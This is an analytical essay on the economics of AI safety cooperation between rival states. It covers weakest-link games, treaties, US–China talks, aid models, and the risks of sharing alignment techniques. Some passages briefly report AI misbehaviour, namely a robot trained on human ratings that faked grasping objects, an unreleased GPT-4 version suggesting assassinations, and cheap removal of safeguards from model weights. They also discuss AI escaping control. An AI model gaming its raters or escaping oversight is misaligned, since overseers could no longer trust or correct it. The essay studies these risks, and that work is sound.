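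But extra effort helps only if all the others do at least as much. In equilibrium, players with lower costs do more, so this happens only if all the others have costs no higher than c. If the chance of that is H(c), the player stops at the effort g where the expected benefit of a little more equals its cost:

(1 − g) × H(c) = c, so g = 1 − c/H(c)

Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the chance that a player's cost is c or less is √c. With two players, a player whose cost is 0.25 would like a safety level of 0.75. The other player has only a 50% chance of having a cost that low, so the first player contributes 0.5. The table shows the average level of safety in the best equilibrium.

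| Players | Everyone's costs are known | Each player knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 |

With three players, the chance that both of the others have costs of c or less is √c × √c = c. Extra effort is then never worth its cost, so nobody makes any, although almost every player would if sure that the other two would too. This complete collapse depends on the costs chosen here, which include some so high that the player hardly wants any safety, but secrecy also lowers the level of safety in less extreme cases.

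Communication can solve the problem if the players can share enough detail. In the draft, if each player can announce its exact cost, telling the truth is an equilibrium, and the players do as well as if they had known everyone's costs from the start. They all match the level that the player with the highest cost prefers. But if players can announce only whether their situation is favourable, they can't all be honest in equilibrium. This is probably because every player would claim to be in a favourable situation, since the claim encourages the others to do more and has no downside for the speaker. A government that says it takes AI safety seriously is sending this kind of message.

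Barbieri and Malueg also find that everyone benefits if one player's costs tend to fall. Transferring technology can therefore raise the level of safety, though they give examples in which it has no effect.

### What a treaty adds

Caparrós and Finus model a treaty in two stages. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. For a summation good, such as cuts in carbon emissions, outsiders benefit from the members' efforts without joining, so the treaties that last tend to be small. Under the weakest-link rule, an outsider can hold everyone down to the level it prefers, so a treaty can raise the level only if the least willing country joins.

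That country would then have to do more than it wants. On Anarchia, a treaty for 3 metres of wall would make the calm resident worse off than building 2 metres, so the calm resident would withdraw. Caparrós and Finus likewise conclude that, for any number of countries, without payments between members, no treaty that raises the level above what the countries would choose separately is stable. With well-designed payments, at least one such treaty is stable. Unfortunately, the kinds of differences between countries that make a treaty more stable also leave little to gain from it.

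Countries that are all alike need no treaty in this model if they settle on the best equilibrium. But in the experiments, the students in the large groups all faced the same payoffs and settled on the worst one. A treaty between similar states could therefore be valuable even without penalties, because each state would know what to expect from the others. It would do little for a state that wants less safety than its partners, because doubt about the others isn't what holds that state back.

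### From students to AI developers

The small number of frontier developers is encouraging. With five developers and the payoffs of the number game, each would need to be about 84% sure that each of the others would choose a high level of safety before doing so itself, compared with 95% in a group of 15. If the United States and China could each make commitments on behalf of all their own companies, there would be only two main players. But each government can promise only as much care as it can get its developers to take.

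The laboratory results also look optimistic because AI rivals would find it harder to judge each other's choices. A student with a fixed partner could work out the partner's choice whenever the lowest number was below the student's own. AI safety has no such number. Even with Anthropic's internal risk report, METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment. A foreign government would normally see much less, so it could easily mistake a careful rival for a careless one, or the reverse.

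The students could also learn by trial and error, since one who chose 7 when the partner chose 1 earned only 60 cents less than by choosing 1 and could try again in the next round. If developers needed seven years to build up trust, and each year carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, they would have a 30% chance of suffering one before they finished. But states can learn about each other without a catastrophe, by watching which rules a rival adopts, whether it delays a dangerous model and how it handles a small accident. These observations are the closest substitute for repeated rounds, but states can learn less from them about a rival's safety than the students could learn about one another from the lowest number.

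The students had nothing to gain by being the least careful. Suppose that in each pair, the player with the lower number also won a bonus of 20 cents. If both chose 7, either could switch to 6, lose 10 cents and gain 20. The other would then do better to choose 5, and so on down to 1, the lowest choice. This would happen even if each player could predict the other's choices perfectly. In an AI race, the prize for finishing first could have the same effect. Trust is enough only if the danger of a shared catastrophe outweighs what a developer could gain by taking less care than its rival.

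### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments learned little from their early talks on AI. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, describes their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, as a failure. The Americans sent experts to discuss technical risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who were more interested in foreign policy and chip controls. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to The Edge Singapore, neither country had seemed about to hand that decision to AI, so the promise required little of them.

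The two governments returned to the subject when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported plans for a protocol to keep the strongest models away from criminals and other non-state groups. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

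Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the same two commitments in nearly identical wording in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Xinhua writes "AI" where the White House writes "super intelligence", a term the White House said both sides had agreed to use. Matching written commitments are better evidence than one side's account of a conversation. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

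On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be more informative than a general promise, because each side can ask better questions about the other's test results if it knows how the tests were done.

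Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific countries on 18 and 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control". More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

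### Would a rival say the same while racing?

A sceptic would expect two governments that intended to race to make all these statements, since each wants the other to slow down and talking about shared risks takes little effort. The theory supports this suspicion. Honest announcements work in Barbieri and Malueg's draft because no player gains when another makes more effort than necessary. But in a race, a state that exaggerates its own caution may persuade its rival to spend more time on safety, and then overtake it.

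In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Both governments have been open about competing. According to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and after Shenzhen he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In May he had said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because of that lead. If he was right, China's interest might fade as it caught up. A Chinese official could also conclude that the United States wants China to be careful so that the United States can stay ahead.

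China's actions at home are mixed evidence of how seriously it takes AI risk. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* finds that talk about AI risk is still more common in China than concrete policy. It cites US government research in which one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. But Chinese authorities published a safety framework in September 2025 that warns of AI copying itself beyond human control, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for severe risks. The tests took money and skilled staff, so they are stronger evidence of concern than a speech, though they don't oblige any developer to hold back a model.

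The article also notes that China has raised its standards without a foreign enforcer before. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. These steps brought China closer to other countries' standards, at least on paper. But China gave up very little by stopping He, whereas a government that restrained its AI developers might fear losing economic and military power.

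The incident channel could provide better evidence than either side has offered so far, because reporting its own failure embarrasses a country and may reveal a weakness. But developers were slow to disclose the break-ins of 2026, even to Australia, an American ally, and the American government can't warn China about an accident that its own companies haven't reported to it. If one side promptly reported a serious failure that the other would not have discovered, that would give the other more reason for trust than another summit statement would.

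## When does it pay to raise a rival's safety instead of one's own?

Even if developers trust each other, safety can't rise above the level that the least willing or least able rival would choose. A careful developer that wants more safety has to make that rival more willing or more able, perhaps by paying for its safety work. Economists have studied a similar decision in foreign aid. A rich country that fears an epidemic can spend money on its own clinics or on a poorer country's, and the better choice depends on how the two countries' efforts combine.

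### Aid without altruism

In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) asked when a purely self-interested country should give money to a poorer one. In their model, the rich country moves first. It can contribute to a public good that both countries enjoy, give money to the poor country, or both. The poor country then divides what it has between the public good and its own consumption.

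Under the summation rule, if both countries contribute and have the same costs, the choice makes no difference. When the rich country gives the poor country 10, it cuts its own contribution by 10, the poor country raises its contribution by 10, and both end up where they started. If their costs differ, the money should go wherever it buys more. The United States can't preserve Amazon wildlife on its own territory, so it would have to pay Brazil to do it. But if the United States can cut emissions more cheaply than Bangladesh, it should cut its own.

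| How efforts combine | What a self-interested donor does |
|---|---|
| Summation, equal costs | Either, with the same result |
| Summation, recipient has lower costs | Gives money and contributes nothing itself |
| Summation, donor has lower costs | Contributes itself and gives no money |
| Weakest-link | Gives money and also contributes, if the good is worth enough to it |
| Best-shot | Contributes itself and gives no money |

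Under the weakest-link rule, a rich donor has to fund the poor country's increase and also raise its own contribution. Suppose the poor country spends half of any extra money on the public good. To raise the level by 1, the rich country has to give it 2 and raise its own contribution by 1, so the extra unit costs 3. If the poor country spends only a quarter of the gift on the good, the unit costs 5. In general, an extra unit costs the donor 1 + 1/r, where r is the share of the gift that the recipient spends on the good. The donor should give only if it values the extra unit at more than that.

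In the model, the two countries want the same things and differ only in wealth. But a country that contributes little because it doesn't care about the public good will spend little of any gift on it. If it spends a twentieth, each unit of the public good costs the donor 21 units of money. Giving money is therefore a poor way to raise the safety of a developer that is careless by choice.

Infectious disease, which Jayaraman and Kanbur discuss, is close to the case of AI. Developing a vaccine is a best-shot task, so they would have the rich country do the research and give away the result. Immunising people is a weakest-link task, which depends on the poor country's capacity and willingness. Matsui and Morduch (2003), in *The Strategy of Global Public Goods*, give the example of SARS, a lung disease that spread from southern China in 2003 and had killed 39 people in Toronto by the end of spring.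 Helping China strengthen its public health services also reduced the risk to the countries that helped.

### Money or the good itself

A donor can supply the good directly instead of giving money, for example by sending doctors and vaccines. Economists call this in-kind aid. It may be no safer than money, because a recipient that can't spend donated vaccines on something else can still stop buying its own.

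*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) works out when giving a poor country cash is equivalent to spending directly on the good there. In one example, a rich country has 8.25 and a poor one has 1.75. Without aid, the poor country contributes 1 and keeps 0.75. If the rich country gives it 3 in cash, the poor country contributes 3 and keeps 1.75. If the rich country instead spends the 3 directly on the good in the poor country, the poor country stops contributing and keeps its whole 1.75. Either way, the aid of 3 raises the level of the good by only 2, because the poor country consumes 1 more.

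Cash and in-kind gifts are no longer equivalent if the recipient is very poor. Under their formulas, if the poor country has 1 out of a total wealth of 10, the rich country's best gift is 3 in either form. An in-kind gift raises the level of the good to 3, but a cash gift raises it to only about 2.7, because the recipient spends some of the money on other things. The donor prefers to give in kind, while the recipient slightly prefers cash.

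The form of aid also matters if one country can produce the good more cheaply. In *Weakest-link public goods*, Vicary and Sandler (2002) compared the two forms in a model where countries choose cash gifts first and contributions second. According to Lei and colleagues, they found that cash may leave both countries better off when the countries are equally efficient. Arce and Sandler (2002) point out in *Regional Public Goods* that a donor with a cost advantage has a reason to supply the good directly.

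Arce and Sandler also warn that the rule that encourages donors to give more also encourages recipients to do less. A recipient that expects help may hold back before any arrives. The donor could threaten to withdraw aid, but the recipient may not believe the threat, because under the weakest-link rule the donor would also suffer if the recipient did too little. Jayaraman and Kanbur compare this to the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which a donor cares too much about the recipient to punish it. They think the problem may be even worse when the donor cares only about itself.

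### What donors and recipients did in the laboratory

Lei and colleagues tested the theory with 140 students in New Zealand. Each student had the same partner for 30 rounds. The pair had 10 units to spend each round, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. Both players could first make an unconditional gift to the other. Each then divided what was left between private consumption and their own public good, and the smaller of the two public goods set the level for both. Some pairs could give only cash, some only in kind, and others could choose between the two each time.

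The researchers chose the numbers so that the form of aid and the split shouldn't matter. In every treatment, the best equilibrium had a level of 3, with 27 points for the richer player and 25 for the poorer one. To reach it, the richer player had to give 1 unit in the more equal pairs and 3 in the less equal ones. The table shows averages for the last 20 rounds, after subtracting gifts from the poorer player to the richer one.

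| Split | Form of aid | Net gift | Level of the good | Richer player's points | Poorer player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 to 3.75 | Cash | 0.89 | 2.42 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| 6.25 to 3.75 | In kind | 0.94 | 2.20 | 22.1 | 20.3 |
| 6.25 to 3.75 | Either | 0.91 | 2.36 | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| 8.25 to 1.75 | Cash | 2.82 | 2.46 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| 8.25 to 1.75 | In kind | 2.73 | 2.77 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| 8.25 to 1.75 | Either | 2.92 | 2.89 | 26.4 | 24.2 |

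The gifts were close to what the theory predicted, but players always provided too little of the good, and the form of aid did matter. Cash worked better in the more equal pairs, because players given in-kind aid wasted more of their money by making one of the two public goods larger than the other. In-kind aid worked better in the less equal pairs. The richer player had to pay for nearly everything there, so mismatches were less of a problem, and poorer players who received cash spent some of it on themselves.

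Given the choice, richer players strongly preferred to give in kind. In the more equal pairs, they did so 212 times out of 279, even though cash led to a higher level of the good. Lei and colleagues suspect that donors wanted to control how the recipient used the gift.

Giving aid seems to have benefited donors only when the gap between players was large. In the less equal pairs, richer players earned between 23.8 and 26.4 points, while the payoff tables show that they could have earned at most 19 in equilibrium without aid. In the more equal pairs, the equilibrium maximum without aid was 25, more than richer players earned on average with any form of aid. But every pair had the option of aid, and players without it might also have earned less than 25.

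### When the donor keeps what it gives

In these models and experiments, a donor that gives away 3 units has 3 fewer for itself. A developer that shares an alignment technique can still use it, and copying it costs almost nothing. The developer may have to lend some engineers to explain the technique, but its main loss is competitive advantage.

Like other in-kind aid, an alignment technique given to a rival adds little if the rival would have developed something similar anyway. The gift then mainly saves the rival money and staff, which it can move to making its models more capable. The donor gets the most safety by sharing techniques that the rival would use but wouldn't have paid to discover.

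A gift can also replace research that would have been useful to others. Matsui and Morduch model a leader that supplies a public good of its own design and a follower that can use it or pay to produce a different version. The follower may accept a version it doesn't much like because it is free. In their main example, the World Bank's advice on economic policy can discourage poorer countries from producing their own ideas. If a Chinese developer adopted an American technique and stopped looking for alternatives, the world might miss a method that would have worked where the American one failed.

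### The donor's test

A self-interested donor should give a rival a safety technique if doing so reduces the donor's expected loss by more than the harm it would suffer from making the rival stronger. The donor's expected loss from a failure of the rival's system is the chance of that failure multiplied by the harm that would reach the donor. That harm depends on the share of the failure's damage that spills over.

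As an invented example, suppose a rival has a 4% chance of a failure that would cost the world $10 trillion, and a donated technique would reduce the chance to 3%. The world's expected loss then falls by $100 billion. Suppose also that the donor's country bears a quarter of any harm that spreads beyond the rival's state, and that a stronger rival costs the donor $10 billion.

| Spillover share | Donor's expected saving | Donor's net gain | Rival state's expected saving |
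|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 billion | −$7.5 billion | $90 billion |
| 40% | $10 billion | 0 | $60 billion |
| 90% | $22.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 99% | $24.75 billion | $14.75 billion | $1 billion |

Giving the technique away pays only if the spillover share is above 40%. Below that, the donor could still sell it. At 10%, the rival state would save $90 billion, so it could cover the donor's $10 billion cost and still be $80 billion better off, provided it believed the technique would work.

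When the spillover share is high, the donor gains most from the gift, but the rival has the least reason to use it. At 99%, the rival saves only $1 billion by using the technique. If the technique slows the rival's models or delays their release, using it could cost the rival more than it saves, and the rival may leave it unused. If the donor thinks there is an even chance that the rival will use the technique, and the gift costs $10 billion either way, giving makes sense only when the spillover share exceeds 80%.

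The $10 billion is the most doubtful figure. In a race, it is what the donor would lose if its chance of winning fell by one percentage point and winning were worth $1 trillion to it. But a government that expected the winner to dominate the world might value winning at $10 trillion. The same fall would then cost it $100 billion. The donor can save at most $25 billion here, so no spillover share would justify the gift. Two governments that agreed about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about sharing because they valued winning differently.

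Other countries would also gain from the gift, because they bear the remaining three-quarters of the harm that falls outside the rival's state. But each would prefer that someone else strengthened the rival. If several developers had a suitable technique, each might wait for another to share it.

A donor can share a technique and still use it at home, but it has to choose where to send its money and its safety researchers. Suppose a failure at home would also cost the world $10 trillion, with the same spillover share, and that the two developers' failures are independent. At a spillover share of 50%, taking a percentage point off its own risk saves the donor $50 billion, while taking one off the rival's saves it $12.5 billion. Helping the rival is then the better use of money only if each point costs less than a quarter of what it costs at home. The two savings are equal at a spillover share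 of 80%, and above that a point off the rival's risk is worth more to the donor.

Under the strict weakest-link rule, the donor would gain nothing from further care at home, so it should spend all its spare safety money on the rival until the two are equally careful.

### Paying a rival not to race

A leader could also offer technology in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear energy while checking that they don't build weapons.

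In the model, two states build up a stock of AI knowledge, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and might complete a "transformative" AI system. The first state to complete one wins a lasting reward, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states equally. At the end of each period, the leader may share some of what it knows.

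Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to win, and the laggard gets a growing supply of useful technology for free. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader does research, and it shares only technology it has already tried.

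If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard far enough behind will give up the race, with or without a deal. If the benefits are somewhat larger and the stakes of winning are high, the deal works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. If the everyday benefits are very large, no gap prevents a race.

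If the leader pays the laggard in cash to stay out of the race, the leader keeps moving ahead and can eventually stop paying, because the laggard can no longer catch up. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. A technology-sharing deal can survive even when one side can't observe whether the other is secretly doing research or hiding discoveries, although it then works in fewer cases.

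Keeping the gap constant may also restrain the laggard. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if two states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A gift that closed the gap could remove that restraint.

Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. Other states, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to giving up an option that the superpowers kept, and won a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 have the means to build them. Security guarantees from allies also help explain the gap. The evidence on civilian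 aid is mixed. Some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian aid are more likely to seek weapons, but one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

Several of the model's assumptions fit today's AI race poorly. The model has only two players, so no third developer can take the laggard's place. It treats technology as safe for the laggard once the leader has tried it, but a method that works on one company's AI may fail on another's. It also requires the laggard to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. Non-nuclear states accepted something similar in 1968, but the superpowers already had the bomb by then.

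The model also leaves out how much each state spends on safety, though Stafford and Trager expect that a deal would reduce the pressure to skimp on it. Accidents in the model happen during the development of transformative AI, and the game ends when a state develops it, so the model excludes the possibility that the winner loses control of its system. If the leader were the careless one, the same deal would remove its only competitor and leave everyone exposed to the leader's final system.

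## Could giving a rival alignment techniques raise the risk?

The donor's test assumed that a donated technique would make the rival less likely to lose control. But the rival might use the technique to build a more capable system, or come to trust its systems enough to give them more dangerous work. Either response could cancel the gain in safety or leave the world at greater risk.

### The case for publishing

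The strongest case for sharing alignment methods rests on the claim that a state loses almost nothing by it. The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should publish their alignment methods, including training code, tests and the results of attempts to break their systems, while keeping secret whatever makes those systems powerful. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers and published it, its adversaries could replace the less safe methods they would otherwise keep using. The United States would keep its lead because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. Alignment methods guard only against loss of control, so a state that publishes one gives up no advantage over its rivals. The post describes this as trading "one second of lead time" for ten minutes on the doomsday clock. It adds that researchers like to publish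 and may leave a country that stops them.

The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also treat safety and performance as separate areas of research, so states could cooperate on safety while restricting performance research. AI companies are often willing to release their work on testing models and tracing where content came from. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) makes a case for a shared interest in safety that doesn't require the United States to trust China, share its frontier models or slow down.

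The post exaggerates in saying that secrecy would leave the risk of someone losing control unchanged. That is true only if the adversary, as the weakest link, determines the risk for everyone. Otherwise, safer American systems also reduce the risk, even if the method stays secret. Publishing the method would reduce it further, if the post is right about what alignment methods do.

### Techniques that also make systems more capable

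Training on human ratings is the standard example of an alignment technique that could raise the risk if a rival had it. The same technique can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better summaries. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) relays a tester's account of a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When the tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating particular leaders in the field. OpenAI never intended to release that version, but a rival with the technique could choose to skip the harmlessness training.

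RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two less obvious examples. A test that measures how well a model can hack could also help a developer train it to hack better. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. These designs don't make models safer, but they make them easier to build for developers with less computing power, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

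*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* grants that training on human ratings improves both safety and capability, and responds by placing methods on a spectrum between the two. States could publish the methods that are mostly about alignment, remove sensitive details from the mixed ones, and accept a small strategic loss where that is impossible. This is sensible, but it contradicts the post's conclusion that publishing has no strategic downside. The post also counts interpretability tools and tests among the methods that add little capability, yet these are the ones that worry RAND. Removing details from a method makes it harder for a rival to reproduce, so the rival gains less safety as well.

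The careless follower described earlier had a 5% chance of building a dangerous system and a 60% chance of then losing control of it, so its risk was 3%. A technique that halves the chance of losing control cuts the risk to 1.5% if nothing else changes. If the technique also doubles the follower's chance of building the system, the risk is 3% again, so the technique raises the risk only if it more than doubles that chance. Tripling it, for example, raises the risk to 4.5%.

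Few techniques are likely to have such a large effect on their own. Guest and colleagues expect alignment research to add little to capabilities by accident, because so many people are already trying to improve them on purpose. Revenue may matter more, since a more useful system earns more and its developer can spend the income on building the next one. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may also require advanced capabilities to implement. A donor might then have to choose between giving a technique the rival can't use and helping the rival catch up.

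### Where rivals can cooperate most safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of cooperation and applies them to four areas of work. Two of the risks come from making systems more capable, since joint research could advance AI everywhere or help a rival more than oneself. Cooperation could also expose secrets, such as the weaknesses of a country's power grid, and it could give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in shared software.

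| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States shape the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster to build dangerous systems |
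| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | The tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues find verification mechanisms and protocols the least risky to share. Verification mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, so it seldom makes a model more capable. A protocol can be limited to what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder to share safely because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full abilities. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once such a method, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

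These findings give only limited support to the proposal to share alignment techniques, because neither verification nor a protocol by itself makes a system better aligned. The researchers suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying or improving themselves without approval, if sharing it revealed nothing sensitive. But they give training on human ratings, the technique developers use most widely, as their example of safety work that also improves performance. A donor could still use verification to check whether the rival had used the technique it was given.

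Mistrust makes it harder to separate safety from capability in practice. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, and that China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe that China is taking their companies' capabilities may not accept that it would use shared safety research only for safety.

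RAND partly accepts the reply that Chinese researchers would soon discover most of the same techniques anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

### Seatbelts, brakes and nuclear locks

An alignment technique can change how people use an AI system even if it adds nothing to the system's abilities. RAND compares alignment techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An army that can't rely on an AI system will keep it away from weapons. If a technique makes the system somewhat more reliable, the army may connect it to weapons, and a fault that would once have caused an error in a report could start a military crisis.

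American officials faced this problem with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States did not do the same for Pakistan. According to RAND, policymakers feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall risk.

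A lack of earlier contact also impeded cooperation with Pakistan and China, whereas American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other before. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Ding compared these cases and found that complexity and trust were decisive. Engineers can explain a simple device in a document, but they have to work closely together to transfer a complex one, which risks exposing each side's secrets. Most alignment techniques probably resemble the complex devices. Alignment training is part of how a developer makes its model, unlike a lock, which can be added to a finished weapon, so a donor might need to know a great deal about the rival's model to help.

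Giving a rival an alignment technique could raise the total risk if the rival responds by deploying many more AI systems. Suppose a country runs 100 AI systems in critical roles, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. A donated technique that halves the risk of each system would lower the total to 4.9%. But if the country then triples the number of systems to 300, the total rises to 13.9%.

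The objection is weaker if doubts about safety aren't limiting the rival's use of AI. A government that already uses AI wherever it can, because it fears falling behind, can't expand its use much, so giving it the technique is closer to a pure gain in safety. The donor would have to judge this case by case, as American officials did with the locks. One of RAND's other concerns is that more reliable AI would make China a stronger competitor, which would hurt the United States but doesn't make a loss of control more likely.

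### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a related problem that can arise even when the developer judges the risk correctly. A developer may keep a very unsafe system in the laboratory because releasing it would put the developer in too much danger, and it can release a very safe system with little harm to anyone. Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the range in between, where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the world.

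Suppose a system would earn its developer 100 and benefit nobody else, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 200 and the rest of the world 1,800. The developer gains on average from releasing the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but the world as a whole, including the developer, gains only if that chance is below 5%.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | Developer's average gain from release | Does it release the system? | Average harm to others | Net effect on everyone |
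|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −20 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 40 | Yes | 540 | −500 |
| 10% | 80 | Yes | 180 | −100 |
| 3% | 94 | Yes | 54 | 40 |

A technique that lowers the chance of losing control from 60% to 30% does great damage here, because the developer then releases a system it would have kept back. Lowering the chance from 30% to 10% helps, since the developer would have released the system anyway. Sharing a technique is therefore most harmful when it modestly improves a system that its developer is still afraid to use.

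The valley exists because the developer ignores harm to others, so it gets wider as the spillover share rises. If that share were 50% instead of the 90% in this example, the developer would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and would release the system only if the chance of one was below 10%. The valley would then run from 5% to 10% instead of 5% to 50%. This is a problem for the donor, because a high spillover share is also the reason to consider a gift.

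Developers can also enter the valley by mistake if a technique makes a system look safer than it is. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was trained on human ratings to grasp objects, but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. They also suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft failed to restrain an early version of its Bing chatbot, because the chatbot's behaviour drew attention to misalignment without doing much harm. Methods that would have hidden the problem might not have worked on more capable systems. A rival that received such methods could miss signs that its own systems were misaligned.

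Their remedies include a licensing system that lets a regulator block a release, and outside auditors who check whether a model is really aligned. A donor can't license or audit another state's developers without that state's consent. But most leading developers now release their models despite known faults, so giving them an alignment technique reduces the risk from systems that people would use anyway. The valley matters more for future systems that even a hurried developer might hesitate to train or release. Guest and colleagues, who raise all these problems, support alignment work and are confident that governments and developers can deal with the problems well enough for the work to be very beneficial overall.

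### Who controls the aligned system?

Guest and colleagues use "principal" to mean the person or organisation that an aligned system serves. They describe a "bad principal problem" when the principal wants to misuse the system. For example, a totalitarian government with obedient AI could watch its citizens more closely and make itself harder to remove. RAND similarly points out that training on human ratings can teach a model to promote either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology.

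*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* warns that AI could free dictators from their dependence on human enforcers, who have families and moral limits. This is unintentionally a strong argument for taking the risk of sharing alignment techniques seriously, because a dictator can replace those people with machines only if the machines obey, and published alignment methods would help to ensure that. The post presents openness as a possible way to prevent AI-enabled authoritarianism by letting the public oversee state programmes. That might work in a democracy whose laws required its agencies to publish, but a dictatorship could use the published methods without disclosing anything about its own programmes.

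Rivals may fear each other's success more than each other's accidents. Lim and Kok quote a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. Many Chinese officials presumably feel the same about an American lead.

This fear reduces what a donor gains from making a rival's system safer. Suppose the donor would lose 1,000 if the system escaped control and 300 if it worked as the rival intended. At a 20% chance of escape, the donor's average loss is 440. If a technique cuts the chance to 10%, the average loss falls to 370. The technique also makes the system more likely to serve the rival, so the donor gains 70 instead of the 100 it would gain if the rival's success did it no harm. A donor who feared the rival's success as much as an escape would gain nothing, and one who feared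 it more would be worse off.

The bad principal problem is less serious for techniques that stop outsiders from misusing a system. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist to get help with a biological weapon, and a model that follows its developer's wishes is more likely to refuse. However, Guest and colleagues cite research showing that anyone with a model's weights can largely remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars. The donor might achieve more by persuading the rival not to release the weights of its most dangerous models.

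### Ignorance, cost and haste

So far we have assumed that the rival uses the technique it receives. A rival that knows how to be careful but doesn't want to be may not use it, so the donor needs to know why the rival's safety is low.

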